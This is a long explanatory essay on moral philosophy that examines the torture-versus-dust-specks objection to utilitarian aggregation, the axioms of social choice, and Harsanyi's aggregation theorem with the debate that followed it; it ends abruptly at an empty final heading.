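# Torture, trivial harms and the axioms of utilitarianism: what non-linear utility can and cannot answer

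## What is utilitarian aggregation, and what is the objection to it?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that rank outcomes by how well people's lives go. The classical version, which Jeremy Bentham put forward in the late eighteenth century, assigns a number to how well each person's life goes and ranks outcomes by the total. Philosophers call this adding across people "aggregation". It allows smaller harms or benefits to many people to together outweigh a larger one to a few.

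One person's pleasure often causes another person pain, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, it is hard to see how a utilitarian could settle such conflicts without some form of aggregation. Aggregation also often gives the answer most people would give anyway. For example, a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide does should go to the rock with five swimmers rather than the rock with one.

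The objection starts from cases that compare one person's torture with tiny harms to an enormous number of people. If harms can be added together, enough trivial harms are worse in total than the torture. Many people find that conclusion plainly false, however large the number, and see it as a reason not to add harms across people.

### Three things called "utility"

The word "utility" stands for at least three quantities in this debate, and arguments go wrong when someone slides from one to another.

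Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person, expressed as a number. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or something else, but the objection does not depend on the answer. The objection does require a scale on which losses to different people can be compared, so that "Ana lost twice as much as Ben" makes sense. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons mean anything, but people who raise the torture objection accept them for the sake of argument.

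Von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's ranking of gambles matches the gambles' expected utilities. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ana is indifferent between $400,000 for certain and a coin toss for $1 million or nothing. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, then $400,000 has a vNM utility of 0.5. This does not imply that $400,000 would do Ana half as much good as $1 million, because the good it does her could be strictly proportional to the amount, and she could simply dislike risk.

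Social value is how good an outcome is overall, counting everyone in it. Classical utilitarianism is a claim about how social value depends on well-being. If the people in an outcome have well-being w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, then

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where V is the outcome's social value. This is the sum rule. No gambles appear in it, and whether vNM utility may stand in for well-being in the formula is a further question.

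### The standard cases

The best-known case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Yudkowsky (2007) picks, as the least bad thing that is still bad, a speck of dust that irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to notice. The choice is between one person being "horribly tortured for fifty years without hope or rest" and 3^^^3 people each getting one speck.

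The number is written in the arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall. A tower of four layers is already far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

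The case has to stipulate that there are no side effects, so that it compares only fifty years of agony with a very large number of blinks. People who hear it for the first time tend to think of accidents. Some of the 3^^^3 people will be driving, and if even a minute fraction of them crash, the specks cause more deaths than there are atoms. The choice would then be between one torture and countless deaths, and almost nobody would object to counting the deaths. The 2007 post excludes side effects only by implication, but in the discussion under a later post, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky (2008) explicitly ruled out car crashes and other distant consequences. The case must also exclude the torture's side effects, including the grief of the victim's family and any precedent that the decision sets.

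The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon had used a more down-to-earth case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him repeated, agonizing shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon says they should not wait, however many people are watching. With a hundred million viewers, the sum rule favors waiting if the interruption harms each viewer more than a hundred-millionth as much as the hour of shocks harms Jones. Bertram doubted that football fans share Scanlon's conviction.

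Scanlon's theory, which he calls contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only on their own behalf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this restriction stops a number of lesser complaints from outweighing one person's weightier complaint. Jones can complain of an hour of electric shocks, while each viewer can complain only of missing a quarter of an hour, since nobody misses all hundred million quarter-hours. John Rawls had earlier made a similar objection, that utilitarianism ignores "the separateness of persons".

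The same restriction causes a problem in the case of the two rocks, where each of the six swimmers has an identical complaint against drowning and the five cannot cite their number as a reason to save them rather than the one. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon's 2002 remark that the part of his book on aggregation was the part "least satisfactory" to him. Banning all adding would save Jones, but because it also creates this problem, most critics want a narrower restriction.

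Alastair Norcross, who defends the utilitarian side, presented a similar case before Yudkowsky did, with a death instead of torture. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) describes a vast number of people with fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills one innocent person, which would end them at once. Norcross calls the claim that some finite number of headaches would make the killing permissible "life for headaches". A consequentialist, someone who holds that an act is permissible when no alternative has a better outcome, reaches this claim from the premises that more headaches are worse than fewer and that headaches and deaths are comparable in value. Norcross accepts the conclusion and argues that most people already accept something close to it. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives but make travel less convenient, and few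 people think the country is obliged to impose one.

Unlike the dust specks case, the headache case also raises the question of whether it is wrong to kill an innocent person when the result would be better overall. Many opponents of utilitarianism think it is. As Norcross notes, they can still agree with the utilitarian about which outcome is worse. Their refusal to kill is therefore no evidence against the sum rule, which ranks outcomes but does not determine which acts are permissible. The judgment that counts against the sum rule is that the world with the torture is worse, even if nobody in it broke a moral rule to bring it about.

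In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a problem with the same structure for benefits. For any population of people with excellent lives, the sum rule ranks some much larger population higher, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at a well-being of 100 have a total of one trillion, and a little over 100 trillion people at a well-being of 0.01 have a higher total. The arithmetic is the same as for the dust specks with the sign reversed, but here the two outcomes contain different numbers of people, so a critic can avoid this conclusion by ranking populations by average well-being. Averaging doesn't help with the specks, because the same people exist whether the torture or the specks occur, and dividing both totals by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

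Writers still use these cases. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the utilitarian verdict in a March blog post, *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, against critics such as Émile Torres, who cites the dust specks as an example of moral arithmetic gone wrong.

### The arithmetic

Small numbers show the mechanism better than 3^^^3 does. Suppose everyone lives at a well-being of 100. A speck costs its victim 0.0001. Torture costs its victim 200, which takes that person from 100 down to −100, a life much worse than a neutral one. The specks then become as bad as the torture when

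number of specks × 0.0001 = 200

which gives a break-even number of 2 million. Take a world of ten million people. With neither harm the total is 1,000,000,000. With the torture it is 999,999,800, and with specks for two million people it is also 999,999,800. If all ten million get a speck, the total falls to 999,999,000, and by the sum rule the torture is now better by 800.

The figures are invented, and a reader may well think that they understate how bad torture is. Different figures would change the break-even number but not remove it. If torture is a million times worse than assumed, the number is 2 trillion. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, *How bad is the torture option?*, a reader tried to build an estimate from the nervous system, assuming that people have ten moments of awareness a second and that each moment of torture is 2^19 (about 524,000) times as bad as a speck. Fifty years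 contain about 16 billion such moments (the reader mistakenly gives 1.5 billion), so the break-even number is roughly 8 quadrillion, which is still negligible compared with 3^^^3. If the loss from torture is finite and the loss from each speck is above zero, some finite number of specks adds up to a greater loss. This is why Yudkowsky could say that a number as large as 3^^^3 makes the calculation unnecessary.

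Anyone who thinks that torture is worse than any number of specks must therefore deny one of three claims: that a speck is bad at all, that torture is only finitely bad on the same scale, or that the total badness is the sum of the badness of each harm. Most proposals for a non-linear utility function are challenges to the last claim.

### The axioms behind the sum

Few defenders of the sum rule ask anyone to accept it without argument. Theorems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual rankings into a collective one, derive it from weaker conditions, or axioms, each of which looks hard to deny on its own. These are the axioms that matter most.

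| Axiom | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | If an option is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better. If it is equally good for everyone, it is equally good. | Curing Ana's headache at no cost to anyone makes the outcome better. |
| Ex ante Pareto | Pareto, applied to people's prospects before anyone knows how a risk turns out. | A vaccine that improves everybody's prospects is the better policy, though a few people will get a fever from it. |
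| Anonymity | Swapping which person has which level of well-being does not change how good an outcome is. | Ana at 100 and Ben at 50 is exactly as good as Ben at 100 and Ana at 50. |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B, then A is also better than anything that B is better than. | If one death is better than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches, then one death is better than ten billion mild headaches. |
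| Continuity | No outcome is so bad that every risk of it, however small, outweighs a lesser harm. | Driving to the pharmacy can be worth it to cure a headache, despite a minute risk of a fatal crash. |
| Separability | People whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better. | Whether it is better to treat Ana or Ben does not depend on how well people in another city are doing. |
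| Replication invariance | A ranking of two outcomes stays the same when every person in both gets the same number of copies. | If two people at 90 and 90 are better than two at 100 and 70, then four at 90, 90, 90 and 90 are better than four at 100, 100, 70 and 70. |

Norcross's transitivity example shows how an axiom that doesn't involve adding can still lead toward the utilitarian verdict. Yudkowsky appeals to separability in a similar way. He argues that saving a life here should count the same no matter how many people already exist on the other side of the planet, and it is a short step from there to saving three lives counting three times as much as saving one.

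No single axiom in the table yields the sum. Anonymity does not, although "everyone counts equally" can sound as if it means "more people count for more". Muñoz (2024) argues in *Each Counts for One* that equality alone implies neither this conclusion nor its denial. For example, one rule ranks outcomes by the worst-off person and uses the next worst-off only to break ties. This rule satisfies both anonymity and Pareto, yet under it no number of specks is as bad as the torture, because the worst-off person is at −100 with the torture and at 99.9999 with the specks. Deriving a sum from equal treatment also requires several of the other axioms.

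### Three places for a curve

People new to the dust specks case often reply that utility is not linear. This reply is ambiguous because non-linearity can enter the calculation at three different points.

The non-linearity can lie between resources and well-being. A thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so well-being is a concave function of income, meaning that each additional dollar adds less. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. It is compatible with the sum rule, since the utilitarian first works out each person's well-being from this function and then adds up the results.

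A different kind of curve relates each person's well-being to its moral weight. Social value is then g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is concave, so raising one person from −100 to −90 counts for more than raising another from 80 to 90, although both gain ten units. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, is inclined to agree with Parfit on a related point, that the reason to relieve a person's pain may vary with how badly off that person will be without the help. Prioritarians still add across people, but they weight each person's well-being first.

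Finally, the curve can relate the number of people harmed to the total badness. The millionth speck would then make the outcome worse by less than the first one did, although it feels the same to the person who gets it. If this curve is also bounded, so that total badness never passes a fixed limit, and that limit is below the 200 units assigned to the torture, then no break-even number exists. Yudkowsky accepts both that two harmful events are worse than one and that two independent occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one, but he treats these as separate claims. Pareto implies the first when the harms fall on different people and nothing else changes. This curve would have to reject the second, which Pareto does not imply.

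## Do the conclusions contradict the axioms?

Utilitarianism does not literally contradict itself, although people sometimes take the torture verdict as proof that it does. A set of axioms is consistent if all of them can be true together, and the sum rule satisfies every axiom in the table, provided that it ranks gambles by their expected total.

Raising one person's well-being without lowering anyone else's raises the total (Pareto). A gamble's expected total equals the sum of everyone's expected well-being, so a policy that improves each person's prospects also improves the expected total (ex ante Pareto). Swapping two people changes only the order of the addition (anonymity). Totals are numbers, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Torture reduces well-being by a finite amount, so a small enough chance of it reduces expected well-being by less than a speck does (continuity).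 People whom a choice does not affect add the same amount to both totals (separability), and copying both populations k times multiplies both totals by k (replication invariance).

### Adding the judgment about torture

Accepting these axioms is inconsistent with holding that one person's torture is worse than any number of specks. Suppose there are N people, each with a well-being of 100, and three options. Under Specks, each person gets a speck. Under Lottery, a fair draw picks one person for torture and the rest suffer nothing. Under Ana, one of the N people, named Ana, is tortured and the rest suffer nothing.

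1. By continuity, if N is large enough, a 1-in-N chance of torture is better for a person than a certain speck. With the earlier figures the chance costs 200/N in expectation, which is less than 0.0001 once N passes 2 million.
2. Lottery therefore gives every one of the N people a better prospect than Specks does, so by ex ante Pareto Lottery is better than Specks.
3. Whoever loses the draw, the result is one person in torture and N − 1 people unharmed. By anonymity each such result is exactly as good as Ana, so Lottery is as good as Ana.
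4. By transitivity, Ana is better than Specks. N specks are worse than one torture, which contradicts the added judgment.

Step 3 also relies on a small assumption not listed in the table, that a gamble whose possible results are all equally good is as good as any one of them. No step adds one person's loss to another's.

The judgment about torture is not self-contradictory either. It follows from the rule that puts the worst-off person first, and that rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity, transitivity, separability and replication invariance. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky warns that people who try to violate utilitarianism run into circular preferences and other signs of "moral incoherence". That is too strong for this case. Someone who holds the judgment is incoherent only if they also accept all the axioms used in the four steps, and some philosophers openly reject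 one of them.

One commenter in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* does so, more or less explicitly. The commenter accepts step 1, that for some enormous number x, a person called John would rationally prefer a 1-in-x chance of torture to a speck. But the commenter denies that a speck in Alice's eye is commensurable with one in Bob's, or Alice's torture with Bob's. Without anonymity, step 3 fails. The position is consistent, but it has a drawback even in cases without specks. By Pareto, torturing Alice and Bob is worse than torturing Alice alone. But to conclude that it is also worse than torturing Carol, we would have to compare Carol's torture with Alice's, which this position rules out.

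### Does adding across people betray the concern for individuals?

A critic can accept the logic and still argue that utilitarianism starts from a concern for individuals but ends up disregarding them. Rawls argued this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A prudent person goes to the dentist, accepting some pain now to avoid more later. Rawls thought that utilitarians apply this way of choosing to society as a whole, which means "conflating all persons into one". Chappell and Meissner point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (2023) that many arguments for utilitarianism do not reason this way. The argument about Ana and the lottery doesn't, because it considers each person's prospects separately. Neither does John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives the sum from axioms about risk.

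Robert Nozick's version, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), concerns compensation. The dentist's patient gets the later benefit, but a person who suffers for others gets nothing back, and "his is the only life he has". Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who would benefit have only one life each too. They also quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts imposing a cost on one person to benefit another.

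Nozick's point is also hard to use in favor of the specks, because nobody compensates the people who get them. A strict ban on uncompensated harms would rule out both options. To prefer the specks on this basis, the critic has to add that fifty years of agony for one person is a worse harm than a blink for each of any number of people, which repeats the original judgment.

A third version of the charge is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Richard Yetter Chappell takes this version most seriously in *Value Receptacles*. He imagines Connie, a consequentialist who has two poison victims and enough antivenom for one. The total is the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep mistake, but does not think that accepting the sum rule commits her to it.

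The mistake comes from what Chappell calls token-monistic utilitarianism, on which only total welfare has value in itself. Each person's welfare then matters only as part of the total, as each bill matters only as part of a sum of money. On the alternative, token-pluralistic utilitarianism, Bob's welfare and Sally's welfare are two separate things, each valuable in itself and equally important. A utilitarian of this kind would be torn between the two victims, as someone might be torn between saving a great painting and an equally great sculpture. She can still make trade-offs, but a larger benefit to Sally does not cancel a smaller harm to Bob. Unlike an investor who puts in $5 and takes out $10, she has reason to regret that harm, for Bob's sake.

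The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Chappell (2018) quotes in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, calls the monistic view a straw man. He argues that the total is just everyone's well-being taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake already values each person's share for its own sake. The money example suggests otherwise, because a person's wealth is just particular dollars, yet people want the wealth without caring which dollars make it up.

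Rawls writes that when the interests of loved ones clash, benevolence is "at a loss as to how to proceed" as long as it treats them as separate persons (quoted in Moran 2025, *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*). Chappell's account answers this. A parent with two sick children and one free evening is torn, but can still see that one child needs the evening more.

The reply works, I think most readers will agree, against the charge that utilitarians care about the wrong thing.

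Valuing each person separately doesn't change the sum rule, so a token-pluralist still prefers the torture to a large enough number of specks, though with more regret. Chappell acknowledges this limit and allows that critics may still find utilitarianism's verdicts wrong.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post objects to the verdict itself, arguing that adding across separate minds creates a "phantom suffering" that no one feels, since no observer experiences a trillion specks at once. It's true that no one experiences all the specks, but no one experiences all five deaths when five swimmers drown either, and few people conclude that five deaths are no worse than one.

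Some philosophers would rather change the utilitarian formula. Lara Buchak defends a version that weights people's interests by how they rank in well-being, and says it escapes Rawls's criticism. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that her defense rests on untenable assumptions. One is that people agreeing on a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

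### Would the victims consent?

Another reply is that most of the people facing the specks would presumably, if asked, put up with a moment's irritation to spare a stranger fifty years of torture. It seems odd for a theory built on people's interests to imply that we should choose the torture on their behalf.

The argument is strongest on the view that well-being consists of satisfied preferences. In the world of ten million people, suppose that each person minds a stranger's torture by 0.0002, twice the harm of a speck. The torture then causes a loss of well-being of 200 for its victim and about 2,000 for everyone else combined, while specks for all ten million cause a loss of 1,000. Under the sum rule, the specks are now the better outcome. A larger population widens the gap, because each extra person adds 0.0002 to the harm of the torture and 0.0001 to the harm of the specks, so there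 is no break-even number. If people minded the torture by only 0.00005, the break-even number would be 4 million, compared with 2 million if they didn't mind it at all.

If this worked, it would defend utilitarianism against the objection without non-linear utility. It is also plausible that people care about strangers. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

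The trouble is double counting, which Bergstrom, an economist, illustrates with two people sharing a home. Alice and Bob can move to a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. It has a study worth $100 to Alice and a lounge worth $100 to Bob, and each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. The benefits seem to total $300, so they should move. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Both are $25 worse off, and caring about each other's loss makes them worse off still. The $300 includes their sympathy for each other's gains but not for each other's costs.

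The specks argument has the same flaw. Minding a loss of 200 by 0.0002 means caring about a stranger's well-being one-millionth as much as one's own. If people care about strangers' specks at the same rate, and each person values every other person's well-being at a fraction a of their own, then

total with sympathy = (1 + a(N − 1)) × total without sympathy

If a is one-millionth and N is ten million, the multiplier is about 11. It raises the torture's total from 200 to 2,200, as before, but it also raises the specks' total from 1,000 to 11,000. Sympathy increases both totals by the same factor, so the specks' total is still larger.

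It also changes how people should vote. Each person loses 0.0002 if a stranger is tortured, but about 0.0011 if everyone gets a speck (0.0001 from their own speck and about 0.001 from sympathy for the others). Someone who agrees to "my speck for the stranger's freedom" is answering a different question, because no single speck frees the stranger.

A defender of the argument can reply that real sympathy is not so even-handed, since many people mind a stranger's torture but not a stranger's speck. In the published version of the paper, Bergstrom (2006) argues for counting only private valuations, on the condition that people's concern for others respects those others' own preferences. Concern that ignores specks fails this condition. Another economist, Michael Hanemann, objects that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. So double counting does not settle whether the argument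 works, which depends on whether a preference about a stranger's life belongs in the sum at all.

There is a good reason to leave it out. Moran distinguishes the subject of a desire, who has it, from its object, which is what they want. If I want a stranger to get safely across the street, the desire is mine, but its object is the stranger's good rather than my own. The desire can also be fulfilled without my ever feeling satisfied. In Parfit's example from *Reasons and Persons*, you meet a stranger with a serious illness, hope for a recovery, and never learn that it happened. The recovery is good for the stranger, but it is hard to see how it made your own life go better.

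Counting such preferences also means counting malicious ones. As Moran notes, following David Hume, people can want to harm someone for its own sake. Suppose that ten million people each want the torture to happen, with a strength of 0.0002. Their satisfied preferences add about 2,000 and the victim loses 200, so the torture comes out better than harming no one. A utilitarian could exclude malice and keep compassion, but then the answer depends on a moral judgment about which preferences deserve to count, when the sum was supposed to settle it.

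Distress is different, because if people learn of the torture and it upsets them, their own lives go worse, and any utilitarian will count that. But the case already excludes side effects, so we can suppose that nobody ever finds out about the torture. That removes the distress and leaves only the preferences. We can remove those too by supposing that the specks fall on newborn babies, who have no views about torture. Anyone who thought the torture worse than any number of specks will probably still think so, which suggests that the judgment never depended on consent.

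### The conflict that remains

The remaining conflict is between general principles and a judgment about a particular case. The four steps rely on continuity, ex ante Pareto, anonymity, transitivity and the assumption about gambles with equally good results. Anyone who keeps the judgment about torture must reject at least one of these principles, but logic does not determine whether to give up the judgment or a principle. Paul Gowder, a critic of Yudkowsky, complained that the case for the torture rests on intuition as much as the case against it does. Yudkowsky largely accepted this, replying that in morality "there is nothing else to argue from". The dispute is therefore about how far to trust a principle when it conflicts with a judgment about a case.

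## Why does utilitarianism add utilities in a straight line?

The principles that conflict with the judgment about torture also support the sum rule. The classical utilitarians hardly argued for that rule. Bentham told his readers to "sum up" an act's good and bad tendencies for each person, and Mill and Henry Sidgwick also took the adding for granted. The best-known argument for it is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which derives a sum from conditions about risk that don't involve adding one person's well-being to another's.

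### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of people and the lotteries they might face. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For each person there is a ranking of the lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is also an overall ranking that counts everyone. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, follow the philosopher John Broome in writing about what is better for a person and better overall. The theorem has three conditions:

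- Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking satisfies those axioms too.
- The overall ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto.

The axioms of expected utility theory are transitivity, continuity, completeness and independence. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. Independence means that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when we mix the same chance of a third lottery into both. A ranking that satisfies all four axioms orders lotteries by the expected value of some vNM utility function.

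Let u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ be vNM utility functions for the n people, and let V be one for the overall ranking. Harsanyi's conclusion is that

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

for some positive weights a₁ to aₙ and some constant b, which makes no difference to the ranking. The positive weights depend on the strength of the Pareto condition. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, separates the cases. If the overall ranking only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, some weights could be zero or negative, and harming a person could then make an outcome better. Full ex ante Pareto makes every weight positive.

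### A two-person example

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people sharing out fruit, but the same proof works for injuries. We can set Ana's utility at 1 if she is unharmed and 0 if she loses a hand, and do the same for Ben. A broken ankle is as bad for Ana as a 10% risk of losing a hand, so its utility for her is 0.9. Deafness in one ear is as bad for Ben as a 40% risk of losing a hand, so its utility for him is 0.6. How good is the outcome in which Ana breaks her ankle and Ben goes deaf in one ear?

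Set social value at 1 if both are unharmed and 0 if both lose a hand. Now compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ana breaks her ankle, Ben goes deaf in one ear | Both lose a hand |
| Apart | Ana breaks her ankle, Ben loses a hand | Ana loses a hand, Ben goes deaf in one ear |

Both tosses give Ana an even chance of a broken ankle or a lost hand, and both give Ben an even chance of deafness or a lost hand. Since neither toss is better for either person, ex ante Pareto implies that they are equally good overall. The overall ranking goes by expected value, so the two tosses have the same expected social value:

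½ V(ankle, deaf) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(ankle, hand) + ½ V(hand, deaf)

Doubling both sides shows that the value we want to find is the sum of the values of two other outcomes, in each of which one person has lost a hand.

We can now work out those two. Let a₁ be the social value of the outcome in which Ana is unharmed and Ben loses a hand. If Ben loses a hand anyway, breaking her ankle is as good for Ana as a 90% chance of being unharmed and a 10% chance of losing a hand. By ex ante Pareto it is also as good overall, so V(ankle, hand) = 0.9a₁. With a₂ as the value of the reverse outcome, where only Ben is unharmed, the same reasoning gives V(hand, deaf) = 0.6a₂. Therefore

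V(ankle, deaf) = 0.9a₁ + 0.6a₂

which is a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights are both ½, the value is 0.75. That is the same as if Ana were unharmed and Ben had an injury with a utility of 0.5.

Utilities add because of how the two tosses compare. Neither Ana nor Ben cares whether their bad luck coincides, so by Pareto it makes no difference overall. The proof also assumes that every combination of injuries is possible. Harsanyi left that assumption unstated, and the philosopher Michael Resnik later pointed it out. It is harmless here because the torture case is imaginary.

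### Counting people equally

Ana's vNM utility has no natural unit. We could have run her scale from 0 to 100, which would have made her weight a hundredth as large. So we cannot use the theorem to determine whether Ana's lost hand matters as much as Ben's. On its own, the theorem supports weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

Anonymity removes this gap, but it requires us to be able to say when Ana and Ben are equally well off. Suppose we can, and take any two levels of well-being, w and v. By anonymity, Ana at w and Ben at v is as good as Ana at v and Ben at w. With the weights already built into the utilities, this means that

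u_Ana(w) + u_Ben(v) = u_Ana(v) + u_Ben(w)

for every w and v. The difference between Ana's utility and Ben's is then the same at every level, so it cancels out of every comparison. One function u will do for everyone, and social value is u(w₁) + u(w₂) + … + u(wₙ).

If one vNM utility function fits everyone, the same attitude to risk must be right for everyone, because a person's vNM utility reflects how much risk to their well-being is worth taking for their own good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find this incredible, but it follows from the axioms.

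Economists who doubt that anyone can compare one person's well-being with another's can't state anonymity in this form. Harsanyi thought they would end up making such comparisons anyway. He argued that a rational, impartial judge acts as if people's utilities were comparable, just as a rational gambler acts as if every possibility had a probability, even when there is too little evidence to estimate it.

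### Is vNM utility the same as well-being?

The formula uses u(w), the vNM utility of a level of well-being, while the sum rule uses w itself. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not closed this gap. The theorem doesn't measure how well off people are, so in Sen's view it "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

Suppose u is the square root of well-being. In one outcome, Ana and Ben both have a well-being of 5. In another, Ana has 10 and Ben has 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, so the sum rule ranks them as equally good. But the square roots add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so adding up u ranks the equal outcome higher. All of Harsanyi's conditions hold, and the result is prioritarianism.

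Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed Sen's criticism and added that the axioms restrict only people's rankings, which many different sets of numbers can represent. If we square each person's vNM utility in the injury example, the new numbers still rank the injuries in the same order, but social value is now a weighted sum of their square roots. Weymark concluded that nothing of ethical importance depends on whether the formula is a straight line, since it is straight only because we chose to write it in vNM utilities.

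The theorem still ties the right attitude to risk in one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. If 5 for certain is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or 0, then u is concave there, and 5 each is better for two people than 10 and 0. To get the sum rule, a utilitarian must also assume that a prospect's value for a person is their expected well-being, which Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis. This hypothesis implies that betting all your well-being, double or nothing, on a fair coin toss is exactly as good as keeping it, which most people would find hard to believe of their own lives.

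### Three replies

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that Sen and Weymark assume a measure of well-being that nobody had before decision theory. Suppose we are comparing cubic boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary speech doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks the word "well-being" was similarly indeterminate when the classical utilitarians used it. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as much better" had no definite meaning. Harsanyi was then free to give it one by measuring differences in well-being with vNM utility. On this view, the dispute is a minor one about what a word means.

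One could also measure well-being by counting the smallest noticeable steps between two levels of pleasure, or by finding a quantity in the brain, such as a firing rate, that corresponds to happiness. Both methods assume that well-being consists of pleasure, and each needs further assumptions about how pleasure works. Someone who accepts these assumptions has a reason to resist Greaves's conclusion. For everyone else, her proposal gives a clear meaning to figures like those in the earlier arithmetic. Calling torture 2 million times as bad as a speck means that a 1-in-2-million chance of torture is as bad for a person as the certainty of a speck.

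In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take up Sen's demand for an independent notion of well-being and reply without redefining anything. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has such a notion and ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, and suppose that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the expected utility axioms and ex ante Pareto. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's ranking must also follow a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, given enough variety among the outcomes, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's vNM utility is a straight-line function of their well-being.

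If vNM utility were, for example, the square root of well-being, the observer would have to rank well-being levels of 5 and 5 as equal to 10 and 0, because the totals are the same, and also as better, because the total of the square roots is higher. No ranking can do both, so anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the utilitarian's own measure of well-being.

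The proof is valid, but a prioritarian can reject its starting point. If caution about well-being is good for people, a classical utilitarian can't extend the sum to lotteries in the way Fleurbaey and Mongin suppose, because the extended sum would conflict with what is better for each person. Their argument makes a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions consistent, but it gives nobody else a reason to become one. They say that it does not establish utilitarianism.

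The remaining reply accepts that utility and well-being differ and builds on the difference. Dietrich (2025) says that vNM utility combines a person's welfare with their attitude to risk in welfare. He argues that Harsanyi implicitly makes society neutral to this risk, which overrides what people want, and proposes that society adopt their average attitude instead. A more radical version, risk-prioritarianism, transforms each person's well-being by that person's own attitude to risk, so that social value is u_Ana(w_Ana) + u_Ben(w_Ben), where u_Ana and u_Ben are different curves.

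That version violates anonymity. If Ana is cautious and Ben likes to gamble, it can matter which of them is badly off, even when neither has taken a gamble. The best defense of this considers policies instead of single choices. Suppose bad times and good times are equally likely. In bad times both are at 10 and we can raise one of them to 20. In good times both are at 80 and we can raise one to 90. If we toss a coin each time, each of them has an equal chance of ending up at 10, 20, 80 or 90. If we instead always help Ana in bad times and Ben in good times, she gets 20 or 80 and he gets 10 or 90. The average is 50 in every case, but Ana has less risk than with the coin and Ben has more, so both prefer the second policy.

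Ben may still object when bad times come, since his taste for gambling has deprived him of help that he would otherwise have had an even chance of getting. Another problem is that scaling the two curves against each other requires a moral judgment that the theorem does not supply. Keeping anonymity requires one shared function.

### A route without risk

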